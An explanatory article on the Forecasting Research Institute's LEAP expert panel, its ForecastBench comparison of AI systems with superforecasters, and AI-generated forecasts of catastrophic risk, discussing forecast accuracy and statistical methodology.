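FRI began LEAP in June 2025 to survey far more AI specialists, and to survey them repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry and 68 economists. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public, most of whom had taken part in earlier FRI projects.

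This time FRI started from defined lists of people, such as highly cited researchers and contributors to leading AI models. About 7% of the roughly 4,000 people on the full lists took part. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of invitees but 28% of respondents, while staff of top AI companies made up 18% of invitees but 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for these differences, and the results hardly changed. However, weighting can correct only for traits that FRI measured, and people who choose to forecast AI every month may be unusual in other ways.

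Each survey has five or six questions. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, and FRI adds prizes for accuracy and for well-argued explanations. For most quantities, panelists give a median, a low value that they think the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below, and a high value that they think it has a 25% chance of exceeding. FRI plans to run the surveys for at least three years and repeat earlier questions to see how people change their minds and whether those who were right about 2026 make different forecasts for 2040 than the others.

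The first three surveys showed little difference between kinds of experts. Economists were not consistently more skeptical of AI than people who work at AI companies. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, but when they differed, they nearly always expected less progress. The public expected even less progress than superforecasters did.

### LEAP's forecasts so far

FRI does not appear to have published accuracy scores for LEAP as a whole. It has pointed out two early surprises, on coding and on the length of tasks AI can complete, in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Most of the other comparisons come from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* by Benjamin Todd (2026), who writes about AI and is a panelist. Neither FRI's comparisons nor Todd's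 are formal resolutions, which apply the criteria FRI published with each question. Todd picked a handful of questions out of dozens, so the table below can't show how often the panel is right.

| Question | LEAP median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | Experts: 75% by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | Experts: 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
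| METR's 80% time horizon | Experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
| US work hours assisted by generative AI | Experts: 4% in 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize problem | Experts: 10% chance by 2027 | OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, September 2026 |

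The clearest miss was on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. When Murphy and colleagues published their results in November 2025, the best score had been 29% since August, and fewer than a quarter of the experts had a median forecast of 90% or more for 2030. AI passed 90% within a year of publication. Even Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had forecast only 32% for the end of 2026.

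He blames two mistakes. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, but he forecast a pace between the old trend and the new one. He also thought of progress in percentage points, although a rise from 2% to 4% may take as much improvement as a rise from 10% to 20%. A score that starts at 2% and doubles at a steady pace gains six points in its first two doublings and 48 in its fourth and fifth, so a forecaster who extends the early gains in a straight line will predict scores that are far too low.

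The coding result is weaker evidence than it looks. LiveCodeBench Pro tests AI on hard programming problems, and a reader of FRI's post pointed out that the set in question had only 15 of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% by solving five. Four earlier models had each solved one, covering three different problems in total, so the jump partly reflects one model doing what several could already do separately. Still, FRI says the question will resolve at 33% or higher, so AI reached the experts' median for 2030 almost at once. Todd's figure for the best score by the end of 2025 is higher, at 53%, possibly because the benchmark's problems change over time.

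METR's 80% time horizon is the length of software task that a model completes four times out of five, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It was 1.5 hours when FRI opened its survey on 20 April 2026. On 8 May, while panelists were still answering, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, just short of the median forecast for the end of the year. Todd had forecast six hours, and in October he thought this was on track.

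The panel's forecast for work hours was too low, but the experts may have overestimated how fast the use of AI at work would grow. FRI told panelists that generative AI assisted 2% of US work hours in late 2024, based on an early version of a study, so a forecast of 4% for 2025 meant a doubling. The study's estimate was later revised to between 1.6% and 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%. The rise from 4.1% to 5.7% is about 40%, though the range is so wide that this comparison is unreliable. The experts' next forecast is 8% for 2027, according to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, a prediction-market page based on the LEAP question.

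Revenue is the only subject on which Todd thinks he may have been too optimistic. He forecast $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026. This was well above the superforecasters' figure, which the companies had already passed by July. He also notes that most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and so far they have been right. People may be better at forecasting how slowly the economy absorbs AI than how fast AI improves, though a forecast of little change is easy to get right over a year or two.

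Panelists answered the Millennium Prize question in August and September 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports expert medians of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Panelists with high forecasts often cited the head of Google DeepMind. He had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes, and might need a year or a year and a half. Panelists with low forecasts tended to ignore this or dismiss it as corporate talk. One quoted the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, who said that AI was very far from having anything serious to offer on any of the problems. The proof came from a different company, 20 months after the DeepMind statement.

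About one in ten events given a 10% chance should happen, so one such event doesn't discredit a panel. Other forecasts were no better. Todd had given a 7% chance of it happening by the end of 2027, and he cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind.

FRI may also have trouble deciding how to resolve the question. The Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, and many panelists gave low forecasts for 2027 and 2030 for that reason. If FRI requires the prize itself, the 2027 question will resolve as "no" and the most skeptical panelists will get the best scores, even though OpenAI published its proof about a year after they made their forecasts. The question's wording, "solve or substantially assist in solving", suggests that the prize is not required.

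### The 23% "chance" of rapid progress

In the first survey, FRI described three scenarios for 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. No measurement could settle which scenario had come true, so FRI will ask the panel in 2030, a method called intersubjective resolution. Panelists forecast what percentage of their fellow panelists would then choose each scenario as the best match. The average expert forecast 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. Murphy and colleagues first reported these figures as the chances of rapid and slow progress.

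The blogger titotal, following up a point by another reader, objected that a share of votes is not a probability. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance. She expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. The share she expects on average is

0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 10% = 17%.

FRI scores these answers by squared error, so her best answer is 17%, even though she thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance. Another panelist might think rapid progress is impossible but also answer 17%, because he expects 17% of the panel to choose it. Readers therefore can't infer either panelist's own probability from the answer.

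FRI corrected the text, which now says the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Karger defended the question, saying that FRI can score it and that it is useful to separate what one stubborn expert thinks from what the experts will say as a group. He also pointed out that the paper's main findings do not depend on it. Those are fair points, but correcting the text doesn't show what respondents meant. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and others probably did too. The public gave the rapid scenario 26%, more than the experts did, though the public expected less progress on most other questions. This could be a sign of the same confusion. titotal suggested asking people directly for their own probability and adding a separate question that FRI can score.

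### How the panel's views changed

FRI's eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, repeated a question from the first about how important AI will be by 2040. Participants answered on a scale invented by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly changed. Some individual answers changed much more, in both directions: 15% of participants went up by more than one level, and 11% went down by more than one.

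The eighth survey also asked about AGI, defined as commercially available AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals at almost all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. AGI counts as having arrived when a majority of the panel agrees that it exists, but FRI asked for the probability of this, which avoided the earlier confusion. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2050. The date by which AGI is more likely than not is later than 2050, because of the 20% chance that it doesn't arrive this century. Interpolating between the experts' answers puts that date in the late 2050s.

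Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a slightly earlier date, 2047. They expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks at METR's 80% success threshold by 2028, while the experts said 2030. In the XPT, superforecasters had expected advanced AI 14 years later than the AI experts did. The definitions and the people differ from the XPT's, but on these questions superforecasters no longer expect progress to come later than the experts do. The newer forecasts were made four months before the Navier–Stokes proof.

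## ForecastBench: AI systems compared with superforecasters

FRI also tests how well AI systems forecast. Since 2024 it has run ForecastBench, a public benchmark that ranks AI systems and people on one leaderboard. In July 2026 FRI reported that several systems had probably caught up with superforecasters, and in September it began publishing AI forecasts of catastrophe.

### How the benchmark works

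A model tested on past events may already know what happened. Researchers used to choose events from after its training data ended, but the stated cut-off dates aren't always accurate, and a model with web search may find articles written after the event. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) described its system as indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench questions. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, concluded that nobody had tested such claims well enough to rule out leaked answers or chance. FRI avoids leaks on its live leaderboard by asking only about events that have not happened yet.

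FRI releases 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from templates and regularly updated data. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) gives examples from September 2025, such as whether the Philippines would have more riots than usual over a coming month and whether Summer McIntosh would still hold a swimming record. The deadlines run from a week to ten years ahead. The other half are market questions, which FRI takes from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One asked whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030.

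The human scores come from a single exercise in July 2024, described in *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025). Five hundred members of the public each spent an hour on 20 questions drawn at random from a set of 200. Thirty-nine superforecasters had nine days. Each began alone with 20 questions. About halfway through, they could read and discuss one another's forecasts and answer more questions. Each question received an average of about eight superforecaster answers, and FRI scored the median.

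AI was well behind the superforecasters at that point. The superforecasters' Brier score (lower is better) was 0.096, and the public's was 0.121. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122 when its prompt included the current market forecast for each market question, and 0.136 without it. Giving models recent news articles did not help. Models did especially badly at forecasting combinations of two events, such as a recession and a record stock market. On a test that included these, GPT-4o scored 0.130 and the superforecasters 0.076. FRI had not asked the superforecasters about combinations, so it multiplied their separate probabilities as if the events were unrelated, which probably understated their accuracy.

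### Comparing people and models that answered different questions

Newer models have never answered the 2024 questions that the superforecasters answered, and question sets vary in difficulty. FRI therefore adjusts every score for difficulty.

For a market question, the adjusted score is the forecaster's squared error minus the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. A score below zero means the forecaster beat the market. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data, Dominus (2026) calculates this score for the 57 market questions from 2024 that had resolved by August 2026. The superforecasters' average Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, so the superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.0173.

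Dataset questions have no market price, so FRI fits a statistical model in which each score depends on the question's difficulty and the forecaster's skill. The model can compare people and AI models that never answered the same question by linking them through other forecasters who answered questions in common with each. If model A scored 0.03 worse than the superforecasters in 2024, and model B scored 0.02 better than model A on a different set of questions in 2025, model B would be 0.01 worse than the superforecasters. This assumes that the gaps between forecasters stay the same from one set to the next, and each extra link adds error.

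FRI averages the adjusted scores on the two kinds of question. In March 2026 it also began converting the scores into a Brier Index, equal to 100 × (1 − √Brier score). A perfect forecast scores 100% and an uninformed guess scores 50%, according to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results.

Index scores from different dates are not comparable. Before converting a market score to an index, FRI adds back the average difficulty of all the market questions, so every forecaster's index falls when harder questions are added. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* gave the superforecasters' index on market questions as 80.3, compared with 75.8 for the nearest AI. By August the superforecasters' index was 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed since 2024.

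### Parity came sooner than most people expected

By October 2025 the best model, GPT-4.5, had an adjusted score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). The public had dropped from second place to 22nd. The best models had been improving by about 0.016 a year, and Bastani and colleagues extrapolated that trend to estimate when models would match superforecasters. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds repeated the analysis in January 2026 in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, after FRI had opened the benchmark to outside teams.

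| | All questions | Dataset questions | Market questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection, October 2025 | November 2026 (December 2025 to January 2028) | June 2026 (November 2025 to April 2027) | March 2026 (March 2025 to December 2028) |
| Projection, January 2026 | November 2026 (January 2026 to November 2027) | June 2026 | August 2026 |
| What happened | No significant difference, July 2026 | AI matched superforecasters, May 2026 | An AI system moved ahead, late June 2026 |

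The projected date for all questions was later than either of the other two dates, probably because different models led on the two kinds of question. The brackets give 95% intervals. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, these cover uncertainty about where the straight line runs, but not the possibility that progress would speed up or slow down.

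The panelists in LEAP expected AI to take longer. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes FRI's report of February 2026, in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. FRI's first projection, already published in October, was a straight line through a few data points, and it came closer than any of the three groups. The panelists forecast when AI would beat the score, which is harder than matching it. One of them expected the last bit of improvement to be "brutally hard". Another pointed out that with new systems entering every two weeks, one would eventually beat the score by luck.

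The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported the July result. The top system, from Cassi AI, and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind showed no significant difference from superforecasters. On a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, writes search queries, and discards results that are irrelevant or out of date. Several language models then make forecasts (o3 and GPT-5 in the version that FRI described in January), and another model uses their reasoning to produce a single forecast. On market questions, if that forecast is far from the market price, a language model reviews it and may change it. This review improved the system's overall score by nearly 0.01, a large gain given that the best systems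 were only 0.017 behind the superforecasters.

FRI gives a p-value of 0.41 for the comparison between Cassi's system and the superforecasters. If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, in the same direction, 41% of the time. The data give no reason to think their accuracy differs, but they are also consistent with the system being somewhat better or somewhat worse. To show that the two are effectively equal, FRI would have to choose the largest difference it considers negligible and show that the true difference is smaller.

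The data cannot yet establish whether AI systems match superforecasters. On market questions, Dominus gives Cassi's system an adjusted score of −0.0220, about 0.005 better than the superforecasters. Combining the published uncertainty in the two scores gives a 95% interval for the difference that runs from roughly 0.029 better to 0.020 worse. The lower end equals the superforecasters' overall lead over GPT-4.5 in October 2025, which nobody described as parity. The p-values for the xAI and Google DeepMind systems were between 0.14 and 0.16. FRI says the results fit parity better than they fit AI being ahead.

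### Is the comparison fair?

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied eight days later with *Not So Fast*. The company has an obvious commercial interest, but several of its objections are reasonable. It argues that FRI is comparing AI systems that keep improving with one set of human forecasts from 2024, and that the superforecasters worked "largely alone, with minimal updating". Superforecasters normally work in teams and revise their forecasts as news arrives.

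The age of the human forecasts matters mainly because FRI needs so many statistical links to compare them with AI forecasts. FRI acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. One possible source of error is the mix of questions in 2024. Forecasters find it easier to beat the market on questions where the market is unsure, so an unusual mix could have helped or hurt the superforecasters. When Dominus corrected for the mix, their score changed by only 0.0006.

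The complaint about teamwork is overstated, since the superforecasters had a group stage and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) scored the median of their answers. A commenter on FRI's October post argued that scoring the median favours people, because the median of a crowd usually beats its individual members. That was a fair objection to the comparison with GPT-4.5, but Cassi's system also combines several forecasts. The complaint about updating is stronger, because superforecasters usually follow a question for months and ForecastBench cannot credit them for that, although nine days is long enough to revise a first guess.

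Good Judgment also doubts that the market questions require much judgment. It cites two examples from FRI's post, whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports statistics and climate data provide much of the answer to these questions.

The most serious objection is that AI systems may copy the market price. FRI reported in October 2025 that GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt, and that 26 of its 122 answers matched the price exactly. Dominus shows how common the problem is. FRI runs its own baseline models with and without the price. Their median index on market questions was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, and the latter is barely better than answering 50% every time. A program that only repeated the price would have scored 70.9. Of the 527 entries with enough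 resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the price in their prompt.

Copying the market prices doesn't explain Cassi's lead, however. Its system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters, who also had the prices, scored 75.6, both higher than copying would have scored. It is less certain that Cassi's system can reliably beat the market. If none of the entries that kept pace with the market had any real advantage, chance alone would still put about two entries as far ahead of the price as these two were. Dominus gives Cassi a p-value of 0.004 without correcting for the number of entries, on the grounds that FRI had already singled it out. But FRI singled it out because it came first on largely the same questions, and luck usually contributes to the top score among several hundred entries.

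Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on US Federal Reserve decisions, in which an AI system that relied heavily on market data did no better than the market. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters were 100% sure of an interest rate cut, while the market's probability was in the low 90s. The superforecasters were right, but their greater confidence made their Brier score on that one question less than 0.01 better than the market's.

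A better check is a contest in which people and AI systems answer new questions at the same time. Metaculus runs one, and its professional forecasters used to win easily. In the second quarter of 2025, they led a team of the ten best bots by 20 points per question. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* puts their lead in spring 2026 at 1.25 points, with a 95% interval from 4.87 points ahead to 2.37 behind. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer lead of 0.26 points, which was far from significant (p = 0.935). These results don't prove that the two groups are equal either, but the spring interval rules out a lead close to the earlier 20 points.

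Individual professionals still did better than individual bots. In the summer, four professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. The choice of bots also matters a great deal, since a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points.

The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. Results from a separate open contest, the summer Metaculus Cup, changed his mind. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says the models are now close and reports that AI held five of the top ten places in the contest in late August. He works with a company that makes one of these AI systems.

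FRI planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, along with questions answered with a range of values instead of a yes or no. It does not appear to have published results by early December. New human forecasts would shorten the chain of comparisons, though Good Judgment expects the same problem to return as those forecasts age. Superforecasters may also now use AI, so the human score could partly measure how well people and AI forecast together.

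### Forecasting with an AI assistant

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, including Karger and Tetlock, studied that combination with members of the public in *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024). They gave 991 people six forecasting questions and an AI assistant to consult as they wished. One group's assistant had instructions to reason like a superforecaster, and another's had instructions to be overconfident and ignore base rates (the frequencies of similar past events). The control group had an older, weaker model that would not give numerical forecasts.

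Both of the stronger assistants, even the deliberately biased one, improved people's accuracy by about a quarter compared with the control group. When the researchers excluded one question with extreme answers, the improvement rose to a little over 40% for the good assistant and just under 30% for the biased one. They found no consistent evidence that weaker forecasters gained most, or that the assistants made the group's answers too alike.

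The biased assistant may have helped because even a slanted forecast from a strong model gave people a sensible range to start from, whereas the control group's assistant refused to give forecasts. The experiment can't separate the benefit of getting a number from that of using a better model, because the control group had neither. The participants were also ordinary people, so superforecasters could gain much less.

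### AI forecasts of catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now asks AI systems about the risks it asked people about in its first tournament. FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of forecasts by four leading models. FRI chooses the models with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of general ability, with no more than one from each family, and publishes their median forecast. The first four, in September, were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5.1.

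| Event that kills at least 10% of humanity | AI is the direct cause | Any cause |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| By the end of 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% |
| By the end of 2050 | 6% | 8.5% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 19% |

These figures imply an average risk from AI of nearly 0.3% a year between 2030 and 2050, almost 30 times the figure for the first 12 months. The average annual risk then falls by about half for the rest of the century. On a similar question, LEAP's experts gave 2% by 2050, a third of the AI median.

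FRI argues that the July result on ForecastBench gives some reason to take these numbers seriously. But the systems that matched superforecasters were mostly specialised ones that search for evidence and combine many forecasts. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind them, a gap that may soon close. The greater difficulty is that ForecastBench has so far scored forecasts over weeks, months and at most about two years, on subjects with plenty of data or an active market. FRI's baseline models were close to guessing on market questions when they had no price to consult, and no market offers a reliable price for a catastrophe in 2050. Models can find published expert estimates, including FRI's, and may partly be repeating them. In the XPT, people who were accurate on short-run questions had no distinctive view of long-run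 risk.

The four models disagree. For 2050, Opus 5 gave 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%, and no outcome in the next few years is likely to show which is closer. The disagreement also makes changes in the dashboard hard to interpret, because FRI replaces models as better ones appear. If a model that agreed with GPT-6 Astra replaced Opus 5, the median for 2050 would rise from 6% to at least 6.75% without any change in the world.

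AI systems, like people, also tend to underestimate progress in AI. Alexander cites a forecast from summer 2026, when top forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof appeared in September. Underestimating progress could make AIRO's risk forecasts too low. When FRI asked each model to assume that AI's general ability in six months would be at the 75th percentile of that model's forecast, the forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42.

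That factor is itself a conditional forecast. When FRI tested AI models on conditional forecasts about a year before Alexander wrote, they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, apparently because they did not fully understand the task. The researchers he spoke to thought AI had improved since then but was still behind top superforecasters. FRI is now testing models on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on many times. They can then compare a model's conditional forecasts with the results.
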